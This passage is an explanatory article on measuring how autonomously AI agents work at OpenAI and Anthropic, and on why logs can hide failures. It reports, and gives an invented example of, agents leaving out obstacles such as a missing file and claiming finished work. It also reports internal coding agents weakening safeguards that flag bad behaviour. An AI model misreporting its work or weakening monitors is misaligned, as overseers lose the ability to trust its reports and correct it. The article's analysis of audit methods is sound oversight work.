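More than two-thirds of the researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In October, agents ran for a total of about 46 hours per researcher per day, or 5.7 eight-hour workdays. These figures may overstate fan-out, because Olsen and Goodrich counted only robots that were working effectively, and running time doesn't show whether the results were any good. Some of the researchers complained of "AI slop".

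Anthropic's closest figure is that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. This figure can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised, so the person may have stepped in. Anthropic also weighted tasks by human working time and had Claude supply some of the ratings. No type of work it measured was fully autonomous.

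Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures. The evaluators could check how often tasks counted as successes had really succeeded, which can't be determined from a published percentage.

### Obstacles that the agent doesn't mention

A person can step in only if they know that something is wrong. A driver can look through the windscreen, but someone supervising an agent that has been working for hours may depend on the agent's own account of what happened.

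*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) compares the two new models with the older GPT-6 Astra. The new models did about as well on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made these omissions much rarer.

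OpenAI found this in tests, so the finding doesn't show how often users receive incomplete reports. This invented example shows how such omissions could affect a usage record. Two agents each do 100 tasks, and in 20 of them an important file is missing. One agent always asks the user for it. The other asks in 5 cases, and in the remaining 15 it uses an outdated file and reports that the task is finished.

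| | Agent that always asks | Agent that often stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a missing file | 20 | 20 |
| Questions to the user | 20 | 5 |
| Tasks finished with no human input | 80 | 95 |
| Wrong results that the user doesn't know about | 0 | 15 |

The silent agent gets a quarter as much help and has much longer turns, although it meets as many problems. Its 15 unasked questions are missed takeovers, which look the same in a log as tasks that went well. Measuring unaided completion would reveal the difference only if whoever judged success noticed the old file.

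Agents can also interfere with the systems that detect problems. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour. The number of warnings could then fall even as the agents behaved worse.

Companies can find some of these hidden failures by checking a random sample of finished tasks, including those in which the agent asked for nothing. Someone who carefully checked 20 of the silent agent's 95 apparently trouble-free tasks could expect to find about three of the 15 wrong results.
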